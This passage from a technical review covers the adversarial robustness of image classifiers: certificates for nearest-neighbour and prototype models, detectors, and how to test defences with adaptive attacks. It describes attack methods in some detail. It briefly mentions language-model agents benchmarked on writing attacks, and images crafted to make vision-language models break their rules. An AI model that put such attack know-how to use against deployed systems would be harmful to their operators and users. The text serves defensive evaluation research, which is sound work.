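The approximation is less dependable for larger k. In Sitawarin and Wagner's comparison of attacks on 3s and 5s, it matched the exact attack for k = 1 and took 2 hours instead of 30. For k = 5, it took 44 hours and found a mean l2 change of 3.247, while their own gradient attack found a smaller one in minutes. Neither region-based attack works on neural-network features, because a flat boundary in feature space is usually curved in pixel space, so the constraints on the pixels are no longer linear.

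A defender who accepts a looser certificate can avoid the regions. With two classes and an odd k, let m be (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. The class whose m-th closest example is nearer to the input wins. A perturbation of size t changes each distance by at most t, so the label cannot change while t is less than half the difference between the two m-th distances. In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A was at −1, 0 and 1, class B was at 3, 4 and 5, the input was at 0 and k was 3. The second-closest examples are at distances 1 and 4, so the label is certified for perturbations smaller than 1.5, while the true minimum perturbation is 2.

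### Removing stored points that are too close together

When two stored points from different classes are close together, the classifier's boundary passes near both. Yang and colleagues' defence, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest training examples needed to leave every pair with different labels at least 2r apart. The classifier then uses only the remaining examples.

The benefit for k = 1 follows from the triangle inequality, provided that the classifier, the pruning and the attacker's limit all use the same distance. Suppose an input is at distance t from the nearest stored example of its own class. After pruning, every example of another class is at least 2r from that stored example, so it is at least 2r − t from the input. The certificate is half the difference between these two distances, which is at least r − t. If r is 0.3, an input 0.1 from an example of its class has a certificate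 of at least 0.2, while an input more than 0.3 away has no certificate from this argument. Pruning therefore works best when the training set covers the input space densely, which is difficult for images with thousands of pixels.

The method chooses which examples to remove by building a graph that links any two examples that have different labels and are too close together. It then looks for the smallest set of examples whose removal breaks every link. Fast algorithms solve this exactly for two classes. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. An approximate solution still separates the classes but removes more data than necessary.

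In the tests with k = 1, Yang and colleagues used the exact attack, so a weak search cannot explain the improvement. Pruning with r = 0.3 multiplied the mean change needed to fool the classifier by 1.19 to 4.69, depending on the dataset, and by only 1.39 on MNIST 1s against 7s. Adding adversarial examples to the training set, instead of pruning it, made the classifier easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets.

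These averages cover only inputs that each classifier labelled correctly, so they leave out any accuracy lost by discarding data. Yang and colleagues' theory addresses this loss. They define the best classifier at radius r as the one that maximises the share of inputs that are both labelled correctly and at least r from the decision boundary. When classes overlap, some inputs have to fail these conditions so that others can meet them, and pruning approximates that choice using the training data.

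### What more training data can achieve

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied whether a plain kNN classifier becomes robust without pruning when it has enough examples. They considered two classes and Euclidean distance, and compared kNN with the Bayes optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that uses the true probability of each label at every point to return the more likely one.

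Their first result is that, for a fixed k, the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This holds when the data have a smooth enough distribution for examples to fill the area around x, the probability of each label changes continuously there, and neither label is certain at x.

The proof relies on small pockets in which chance has produced the wrong majority. Suppose one label has probability 90% throughout a small area around x, and k is 5. The chance that the five examples nearest to a given point all have the less likely label is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With enough data, the area contains a million separate groups of five, and in at least one of them all five examples almost certainly have the less likely label. An attacker can change the prediction by moving x to that group. The same argument applies to a smaller area, given more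 data.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 can stay fairly accurate even as the smallest adversarial change approaches zero. If the more likely of two labels has probability 90% at every point, the classifier's accuracy approaches 82% as the training set grows.

The result is less relevant where people agree on the label, as they do for most handwritten digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that kNN can be accurate and robust well inside a region where one label is certain. But random labelling errors in the training set also count as uncertainty, so a large dataset with 1% wrong labels spread evenly meets the result's uncertainty condition almost everywhere.

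In their second result, k grows with the training set. If k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of examples, the region in which kNN is robust approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier. With this many neighbours voting, the average label in every neighbourhood is close to its expected value, and the chance pockets disappear.

This k is far too large in practice. For MNIST, d is 784 and n is 60,000, which gives a k of about 22,700 even if the unspecified constants in the theorem are ignored. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the votes would come from other digits. Whether kNN needs such a large k was an open question. The guarantee is also limited by the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier, which may have boundaries close to many inputs.

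Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore proposed a modified rule with k = 1, which cleans the training set before use:

1. For each training example, take a vote among a moderately large number of its neighbours, and record a label only if the majority is clear.
2. Mark the example as reliable if its own label matches that vote and every training example within distance r received the same result.
3. Keep all the reliable examples, and as many others as possible without leaving two examples with different labels within r of each other.
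4. Classify new inputs by the nearest remaining example.

In the experiments, at least 95% of the votes had to go to one label, and a training set of 2,000 examples required about 157 voters. The proof guarantees that, with high probability, the resulting classifier has no adversarial change smaller than r − 2τ in regions with enough data and a clear majority label. The margin τ can shrink as the training set grows. Unlike the result for ordinary kNN with a fixed k, this guarantee allows some uncertainty about the labels.

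Unlike adversarial pruning, the modified rule always keeps the reliable examples, even if dropping them would leave a larger training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri argued that keeping the largest separated set is unstable because the set can change a lot between data samples. But Yang and colleagues found that, under the exact attack, pruning did better than the modified rule on five of their nine datasets and equally well on the other four. On MNIST 1s against 7s, the modified rule increased the mean change needed for a successful attack by only 6%.

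### Certificates that pass through a network

The certificates above apply to the space in which the classifier measures distance. If that is a feature space, a margin of ε protects only against pixel changes of up to ε/L, where L is the network's stretch factor. The smallest L that holds for a network is its Lipschitz constant.

Let d_same be the feature distance from x to the nearest stored example of its own class, and d_other the distance to the nearest example of any other class. With k = 1, the margin is at least half the difference between them, so the label cannot change while

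‖δ‖ < (d_other − d_same) / (2L)

If the distances are 3 and 1, half their difference is 1, and dividing by L certifies changes below 1 when L is 1 but only below 0.01 when L is 100. When the features use Euclidean distance, the defender can instead divide the exact distance to the boundary in feature space by L. That distance is at least as large as the half-difference.

This formula certifies little for ordinary networks because training does not limit L. Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much the features of several MNIST networks stretched the most sensitive direction around each of 1,000 test images. The average was 26.2 for an ordinary network and 1.8 for the same network with l2 adversarial training. These measurements apply only very close to each image, so the L that a certificate needs may be much higher. Even with L = 26.2, certifying an l2 change of 0.5 would require the nearest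 example of another class to be 26.2 units further away than the nearest example of the right class.

Finding L is also hard. According to Khan and colleagues, computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives an upper bound. For eight layers that each stretch distances by at most 2, that bound is 256, but the true value may be far lower because one layer's most sensitive direction need not match the next layer's.

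Forcing L to be small during training also tends to reduce all feature distances, including the gap between d_other and d_same, so halving L does not necessarily double the certificate. In the extreme case, a network that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 but cannot distinguish any classes.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the approach on MNIST with an autoencoder whose encoder had L = 1 by construction. For each perturbation size, the table shows the share of test images that keep their classification under every smaller l2 perturbation.

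| Where the classifier measures distance | Clean accuracy | Below 0.5 | Below 1 | Below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 9.8% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 80.0% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 76.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Bottleneck (the encoder's output) | 97.5% | 26.7% | 0.01% | 0% |

Raw pixels gave the best certificates, and the network added less than a percentage point of clean accuracy. Its layers could shrink distances but not stretch them, so the gap between classes narrowed with depth. The certificates were also conservative. For the first layer, the average certified radius was 0.86, while an attack needed an average change of 1.82. The average smallest change that alters the prediction lies between these figures, since the attack was not guaranteed to find it.

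Khan and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their prototype classifiers. Their noise penalty does not guarantee any value of L, so they describe their robustness results as empirical.

### Certified prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier that compares raw pixels avoids the problem of L, and its prototypes can be chosen to make the certificates large. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) certified such classifiers using half the difference between an input's distances to the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes. This takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes those distances.

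Voráček and Hein tightened the certificates by using the exact boundary between prototypes and by requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some changes that the plain formula allows. On MNIST, the half-difference certified an average l2 change of 0.39 for their classifier. The boundary formula raised this to 1.86, the pixel limits raised it to 1.96, and the exact minimum was 1.99.

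Better certificates also showed that an existing type of model was more robust than previously proved. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% accuracy for their MNIST classifier at an l2 limit of 1.58. Voráček and Hein's exact calculation gave 67.1% for the same type of model.

They also trained their own classifier, with 400 prototypes per digit, to maximise the certificates up to a cap. The cap stops training from giving a few images very large margins at the expense of the rest. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any l2 change within the limit.

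| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l2 limit 1.5 | l2 limit 1.58 | l2 limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest training image (k = 1) | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Best neural network with a deterministic certificate | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Randomised smoothing, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% |
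| Randomised smoothing, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, and its certificates hold with high probability instead of certainty. With less noise it beats the prototypes at 1.5 but certifies nothing at 2. The prototypes have the best results among the deterministic methods, and their certificates are exact and take about half a second per image. Learning the prototypes gives much higher certified accuracy than storing every training image.

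The same classifier can be certified in several norms at once. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.8% against an attacker who could choose among an l1 limit of 1, an l2 limit of 0.3 and an l-infinity limit of 0.1. A neural network designed for this combined task reached 79.2%.

Prototypes are less competitive against larger l-infinity changes. Voráček and Hein trained a version that also compares images by l-infinity distance. Its certified accuracy at a limit of 0.3 was 78.7%, compared with about 93% for the best neural networks in their evaluation. Computing the exact minimum adversarial change is NP-hard for classifiers that use this distance, so the researchers relied on lower bounds. The strongest attack left accuracy at 78.9%, so the bounds were tight.

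Classifiers that compare photographs by pixel distance can be inaccurate even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 version of Saralajew and colleagues' classifier labelled 48.6% of clean images correctly. Voráček and Hein therefore replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed network, here AlexNet, and compares the normalised activations from several layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy was 40.5% against changes limited in LPIPS distance. In their comparison, a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) had adversarially trained for this measure had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack.

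This certificate doesn't cover small pixel changes. It holds only if the attacker moves the image a limited distance in AlexNet's features, but AlexNet has no useful limit on L, so a small pixel change can move those features a long way. Voráček and Hein found that accuracy fell to 49% at an l-infinity limit of 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. An adversarially trained network typically keeps about half of its accuracy at 8/255. The perceptual certificate is therefore valid only against an attacker who must keep the LPIPS distance small. Its practical value depends on whether LPIPS reflects what people see even in images designed to exploit it, and the loss of accuracy under barely visible changes suggests that it does not.

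### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The proofs so far concern classifiers that must label every input. The proof behind Tramèr's test of published detectors shows that, apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance, a detector's task is no easier, even though it can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

A detector that is robust to changes of size up to ε on an image x accepts x with the right label y and accepts nothing within ε of x with any other label. To classify a possibly altered image x′, one can search every image within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label the detector gives that image.

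If x′ lies within ε/2 of x, this procedure always returns y. The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image z that the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x, which means the detector must label it y. The factor of two comes from adding the distances from z to x′ and from x′ to x.

The proof does not account for how long the search takes. For a detector that is robust at l-infinity 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the classifier would have to search all images within 4/255 of the input. Each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine values in that range, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. No computer could check them all, and a gradient search might miss the ones the detector accepts. However, the construction needs no extra training data, so if a robust detector can be trained on a small dataset,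 a robust classifier can be learned from the same data.

A detector's reported accuracy could be correct even if, by Tramèr's test, it implies an implausibly robust classifier. That classifier would be extremely slow, and it might succeed where all practical ones fail.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on an image x can be converted into a detector that is robust at ε on x. The detector rejects any image x′ unless the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of x′. If the detector accepts an image x′ within ε of x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so x and x′ must share the midpoint's label.

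For most networks, checking every point within ε/2 of an input is as impractical as Tramèr's search, but a prototype classifier with exact certificates can do this check directly. Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier, which has 75.5% certified accuracy at an l2 limit of 1.5, would become a detector with 75.5% certified robust accuracy at a limit of 3. The detector would have a high false positive rate, because it would reject the roughly 22% of clean test images that the classifier labels correctly but cannot certify at 1.5.

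## What a fair robustness evaluation of these defences requires

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to test a defence by trying hard to break it. They asked researchers to state precisely what the attacker knows and may change, design an attack for that defence, and run simple checks that the attack works. Most researchers soon followed this advice, at least in form. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the newer defences they analysed.

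### Why thirteen evaluations failed

Tramèr and colleagues considered only defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and when two seemed to rely on the same idea, they kept one. They read each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might fail, then wrote an attack, usually plain gradient descent with a better loss function. They needed no new techniques, so the defenders could have run the same attacks. The table shows how five of the thirteen defences failed; the first four results are for CIFAR-10.

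| Defence | What the successful attack did | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image | 0.16%, down from 50.0% |
| The Odds are Odd, a detector | copied the outputs of a genuine image from another class, averaged over the detector's random noise | 0% at 8/255 |
| Generative classifiers with a detector | optimised one of four loss terms and copied the class scores of genuine images | 1% at 8/255 |
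| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | optimised the distances to the class centres directly | under 0.5% at 0.031 |
| Error-correcting codes | removed steps that disrupted the gradient and tried several target classes | 5% at 0.031 |

Many defenders tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others attacked every component of a complicated defence at once. One such defence, a generative classifier, computes four loss terms for each class, and its designers' attack on the whole system failed even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term had much influence on the class scores, and that attacking it alone worked better.

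Some attacks failed because their loss was hard to optimise. Others used a loss that Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistent, meaning that a better value does not bring the attacker closer to success. With such a loss, even a perfect search could return an image that the defence handles correctly, so extra steps and restarts don't help. The attack that Cohen and colleagues ran on their own detector had this flaw, because it kept the image near examples of the class that the attacker wanted to move it away from.

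When defenders also use a weak attack for adversarial training, the network learns to resist the examples that the attack finds but stays vulnerable to those it misses. Many of the combined defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Feature adversaries, the method of Sabour and colleagues, defeated many of the detectors. The Odds are Odd detector adds random noise to an input and checks how much the network's outputs change, since adversarial images from standard attacks are often more or less sensitive to noise than clean images. A feature adversary copies the network's outputs for a genuine photograph from another class, so it tends to react to noise as that photograph does. These images reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise during the attack reduced it to zero.

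### Attacking the decision that the system makes

An adaptive attack should optimise the score that the deployed system compares with its threshold, including any preprocessing. Attacking one layer, or a distance that only resembles the score, does not measure the robustness of the deployed system. If the real score has no useful gradient, the attacker needs a surrogate loss, and the evaluator has to check that the surrogate tracks the system's real decision.

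Evaluators can check an attack's loss by computing it on a genuine image of another class. The defence will normally accept such an image and give it the other class's label, so the image meets every goal of the attack except keeping the change small. It should therefore score well on the loss once the penalty for the size of the change is left out. If it scores badly, the loss is steering the search away from images that would succeed.

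An attack on a neighbour vote has to recompute the nearest neighbours as it changes the image. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack did not, which made the defences look more robust than they were. The evaluator should check the defence's actual decision throughout the search and keep the smallest successful change, because the last image in the search isn't always the best.

One guide sample or starting point is rarely enough, because the search can get stuck. If each start had an independent 30% chance of finding an adversarial example that exists, a single start would miss it 70% of the time, and five starts would all miss it 17% of the time. Real starts are not fully independent, so the evaluator should keep adding them until the results stop changing.

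An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on practically every input. If it doesn't, its search for adversarial examples is broken, as it was in the original test of local intrinsic dimensionality.

A related check showed that the accuracy reported for the error-correcting defence, almost 40% at an l-infinity limit of 0.5, was too high. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

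The evaluator should also run gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks, which don't depend on the defence's gradients. If either finds an adversarial example that the white-box attack missed, the white-box attack is too weak. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the white-box attack is strong enough.

### Counting detection and misclassification together

When a system has a detector, the evaluator has to count the images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. The invented figures below show two attacks on the same 1,000 inputs.

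| Attack | Images that fool the classifier | Of these, flagged by the detector | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 980 | 931 | 49 |
| Adaptive | 800 | 40 | 760 |

The adaptive attack gets past the whole system 76% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the oblivious attack. It fools the classifier less often, 80% of the time instead of 98%, because it must also produce images that the detector accepts. Measuring only how often each attack fools the classifier would therefore make the adaptive attack look weaker.

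A detection rate can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If an attack on 1,000 inputs fools the classifier on 50 and the detector flags none of those 50, the detection rate is 0%, but only 5% of the attacks succeed.

Separate average failure rates for the classifier and the detector can't replace a count of the attacks that get past both. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on half of 1,000 inputs and the detector accepts half of the altered images. The number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 0, if the two sets of images don't overlap, to 500, if they are the same. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 250, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent. They often aren't, because the same change to an image affects both the classifier and the detector.

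### Thresholds, baselines and human judgement

The threshold determines how many clean images a detector wrongly rejects, so the evaluator should set it on clean images not used to fit the detector. One of Borji's detectors had a 77% false positive rate because its threshold was not set this way. The evaluator should report clean accuracy and the false positive rate with every robustness figure, since a defender can improve that figure just by rejecting more inputs.

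A test set that is half adversarial can understate how much false positives matter in practice. Suppose one query in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but rejects 5% of clean images. Out of 100,000 queries, it would flag all 100 attacks and 4,995 legitimate images, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

The evaluator should compare a neighbour vote or a prototype rule with the same adversarially trained network using its ordinary output layer. This separates the effect of the similarity rule from that of the features. The evaluator should attack both versions equally hard, with a suitable loss for each.

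People who haven't seen the originals should also label a sample of the altered images, to check that the attack hasn't turned one class into another. This matters most for large perturbation limits and for attacks that only minimise the size of the change. Defenders who argue that successful attacks changed the true class need to show that people misread the images that fooled the defence, because a few ambiguous examples don't excuse the rest.

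Published code lets other researchers find problems that aren't clear from the paper. Tramèr and colleagues had access to the code for all thirteen defences, and studying it helped them identify where each might fail. They also contacted the defenders before submitting their paper, and all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. When a later attack overturns a result, the defenders should correct the original code and claims, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for their single-layer vote.

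### What a standard attack suite can miss

AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning by the evaluator. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual classification loss, and the other uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between the network's outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large outputs don't make its gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps those that help.

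Using AutoAttack avoids many common errors in testing ordinary classifiers, such as a badly chosen step size. But it searches only for inputs that the classifier mislabels. If the evaluator runs it on the classifier and then passes the results to a detector, the attack is oblivious to the detector, however strong it is.

A neighbour vote creates a different problem, because three of the four attacks need gradients and a vote count provides none. Square, which uses random search, can still work if the vote shares change often enough to guide it. This can happen with k = 75, where the correct class can lose one vote at a time, but with k = 1 the vote shares stay the same until the label flips, so they can't guide the search.

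An evaluator can give AutoAttack a smooth approximation of the defence, but the approximation needs the same checks as any other surrogate loss. AutoAttack would also have to test its results on the real defence, since an image that fools the approximation may not fool the defence itself.

A well-known attack can fail because of how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used AttackBench to compare 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave each attack the same number of passes through the network and kept the best image it found. One version of the automatic-step attack used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on their measure of effectiveness on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An evaluator should therefore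 test the attack code on an undefended network and on a defence that others have already broken.

### Robustness at more than one limit

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit can also give a misleading ranking, because one defence may be better against small changes and another against large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead plot the share of images that remain correctly classified at every limit:

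ρ(ε) = share of test images x with d(x) > ε

Here d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change that any attack has found for x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier was already wrong. Varying the limit for AutoAttack's l2 results on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences at least five places in the ranking.

They also combine several minimum-norm attacks by keeping the smallest successful change for each image. Suppose one attack fools the model on three images with changes of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, and another needs 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The combined result is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which is a better estimate of the smallest changes that fool the model than either attack gives alone. Scionis and colleagues call the best result from the whole pool of attacks the attack frontier.

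Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they choose a smaller set. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack brings the combined result closest to the frontier per extra query. They tested the resulting sets on 13 defences not used to choose the attacks. For l2 changes, a set limited to 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of them, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For l1 changes, a set limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the 13, and one limited to 12,000 did so on all 13.

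Minimum-norm curves suit similarity-based defences, because researchers often report only the mean change needed to fool them. But the frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. If every attack ignores the detector or loses its gradient at the neighbour vote, they will all miss the same adversarial examples, and an attack could match the frontier but still be far from the true minimum. An evaluator would therefore have to add attacks written for the defence.

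### Can software write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, tests whether language-model agents can write such attacks on their own. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences.

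These figures are for 2025 models, and coding agents have improved considerably since then. A current agent might do much better, but if it failed to break a defence, that would still be weak evidence that the defence works.

Talluri also presents a tool that screens models for gradient masking before the evaluator runs compute-heavy attacks, and reports that 92% of its warnings were correct. The result comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, so it needs confirmation. Even a correct warning shows only that the gradient is unreliable, and someone still has to design a loss that works.

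### Three recent detectors

*FeatureLens*, *GraphRectify* and a detector based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance all appeared in 2025 or 2026, well after researchers had established these standards. Their evaluations meet the standards to very different degrees.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 numbers. Most summarise its frequencies and edges, and one measures its distance from a reference set of clean images. A small classifier uses these to decide whether the image is adversarial. Its accuracy was at least 97.8% when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when the attacks differed.

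All of these attacks were oblivious, meaning that none of them tried to avoid detection. Training on one and testing on another shows only whether the detector recognises unfamiliar attacks. The results on images designed to make vision-language models break their rules also suggest that the attacks were not trying to evade the detector. Detection accuracy rose from 86.82% when changes to the image were limited to 16/255 to 98.20% with no limit. An attacker trying to evade the detector would benefit from a larger limit, because every smaller change would still be available.

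Yang, Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that clean and adversarial images are separable. They show that if an attack moves an image's 51 features far enough, a straight boundary can separate the original from the altered version. But the proof uses a separate boundary for each pair of images, and such a boundary exists for any two different points. It doesn't establish that one boundary works for all images, or that an attacker has to move the features at all.

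A proper test would optimise the image to fool the target network while keeping the detector's score low. Most of the 51 features come from standard filters and frequency calculations, which have useful gradients or smooth approximations. One version of the detector uses decision trees, which have no useful gradients. An attacker could optimise against the small neural-network version and test the resulting images on the tree version, or use a gradient-free attack.

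Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) went considerably further in *GraphRectify*. Their detector compares a network's features at four depths and looks for unusual relationships between them. To reuse the detector after replacing the protected network, they kept the old network running and used its features to correct those of the new one. They tested this on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs) and SVHN, using four attacks, each designed to fool both the classifier and the detector at l-infinity 8/255. The reused detector's average AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network.

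The detector's average accuracy at its fixed threshold was 70.8%. If half of the test images were clean, its false positive rate and the share of altered images it missed add up to 58.4%. A false positive rate of 5% would mean missing about 53% of the altered images. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 9.0%, so it misclassified about 91% of altered images. Under these assumptions, between 44% and 53% of altered images would have been both misclassified and missed by the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report neither this joint rate nor the false positive rate.

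The attacks may not have been very strong either. The single-step attack reduced the AUC to 0.836, but the 100-step attack reduced it only to 0.912, when more steps should normally make an attack stronger. The attacks gave fixed, equal weights to the classifier and detector losses, so they may have used the extra steps to increase confidence in a label that was already wrong. The detector had also trained on images from a multi-step attack, which could have made similar attacks easier to recognise. The selective method of Bryniarski and colleagues would be a useful next test because it targets the detector whenever the label is already wrong.

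These attacks also may not have covered the full defence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far block gradients through the old network during training, which is sensible because they don't want to change that network. But an attacker needs those gradients, since altering the image changes the features of both networks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not say whether they restored the gradients for their attacks.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in two spaces. The first is the usual feature space of a network. To create the second, they multiply each pixel value by 10^k, drop the fraction and round to the prime just below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures how differently two groups of points are arranged, even if they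 lie in different spaces. A classifier uses this and related measures to decide whether the two neighbourhoods differ in a suspicious way.

Against 13 oblivious attacks and image distortions on CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate in every case except Gaussian blur. The comparison with older detectors was less fair. Kaul and colleagues set the threshold of the Mahalanobis detector to reject 15% of clean training images. If it rejected the same share of clean test images, its accuracy on a balanced set, with equal numbers of clean and altered images, could not exceed 92.5%. It reached 91.3% against projected gradient descent, compared with 97.8% for the new detector, so the threshold could explain most of that gap, but not the 29-point gap under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which on a balanced set means that it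 flagged every image.

Their adaptive attacker knows the network and the rounding method but not the secret bits. The attack maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · average over random b of C(x′, x; b)

where L is the classifier's loss on the true label, b is a possible set of secret bits and C is the distance between the features of x′ and those of the original x in both spaces. The detector still flagged 84% to 90% of the altered images across three datasets.

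This attack does not optimise the detector's score. Its penalty C is large for a genuine image of another class, because the image's features are far from those of x, even though the detector would normally accept that image. The attack must therefore change the label while keeping the features close to those of x, whereas the detector only requires the image's two neighbourhoods to fit together normally. The second version of the attack doesn't fix this, because it only doubles the weight on one part of C. A better attack would target the detector's final score and use guide samples from other classes.

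The proofs by Kaul and colleagues don't close this gap, because their lower bound on how much an attack changes the Gromov–Wasserstein distance can be zero. To show that the bound grows with the size of the perturbation, they assume that a perturbation moves the image's features by a typical amount for its size. An adaptive attacker can look for perturbations that violate this assumption, so the result isn't a certificate of the kind available for some nearest-prototype classifiers.

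### When secret randomness counts as a key

The secret bits seem easy to replace after a leak, unlike a secret set of training images. The defender could draw new bits, round the stored images again and refit the detector. It is therefore reasonable to withhold the bits from the attacker in one test, but the evaluator still has to find out how much protection the secrecy provides.

The secret bits seem to provide little protection. With k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so changing a secret bit moves a pixel by at most 0.0036 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, changing the bits moves the rounded image by at most 0.2 in l2 distance, well below the usual attack limit of 0.5. An attacker who picks bits at random would therefore get almost the same rounded image as the defender.

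Kaul and colleagues also found that average detection accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8. At k = 8, the rounding moves a pixel by at most about two millionths, so the second space is practically the same as the original pixels. The secret bits can hardly explain why the detector works at that setting. The adaptive attack more likely failed because of the weak loss.

To test whether a secret protects a system, an evaluator should run the same strong attack with and without knowledge of the secret. If the results are similar, the secret isn't protecting the system. If the attack works much better with the secret, the evaluator should also try an attacker who draws a substitute secret and transfers the result, and one who learns from the system's responses. Feng and colleagues used Blacklight's responses to defeat it without learning its secret value.

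A defence that draws new random values for every query must also be tested against repeated attempts. The attacker can average over many draws, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and can also submit the same image again. If the detector catches a particular image 90% of the time and attempts are independent, the image has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. The evaluator should therefore state how many attempts the attacker may make and report how often at least one succeeds.
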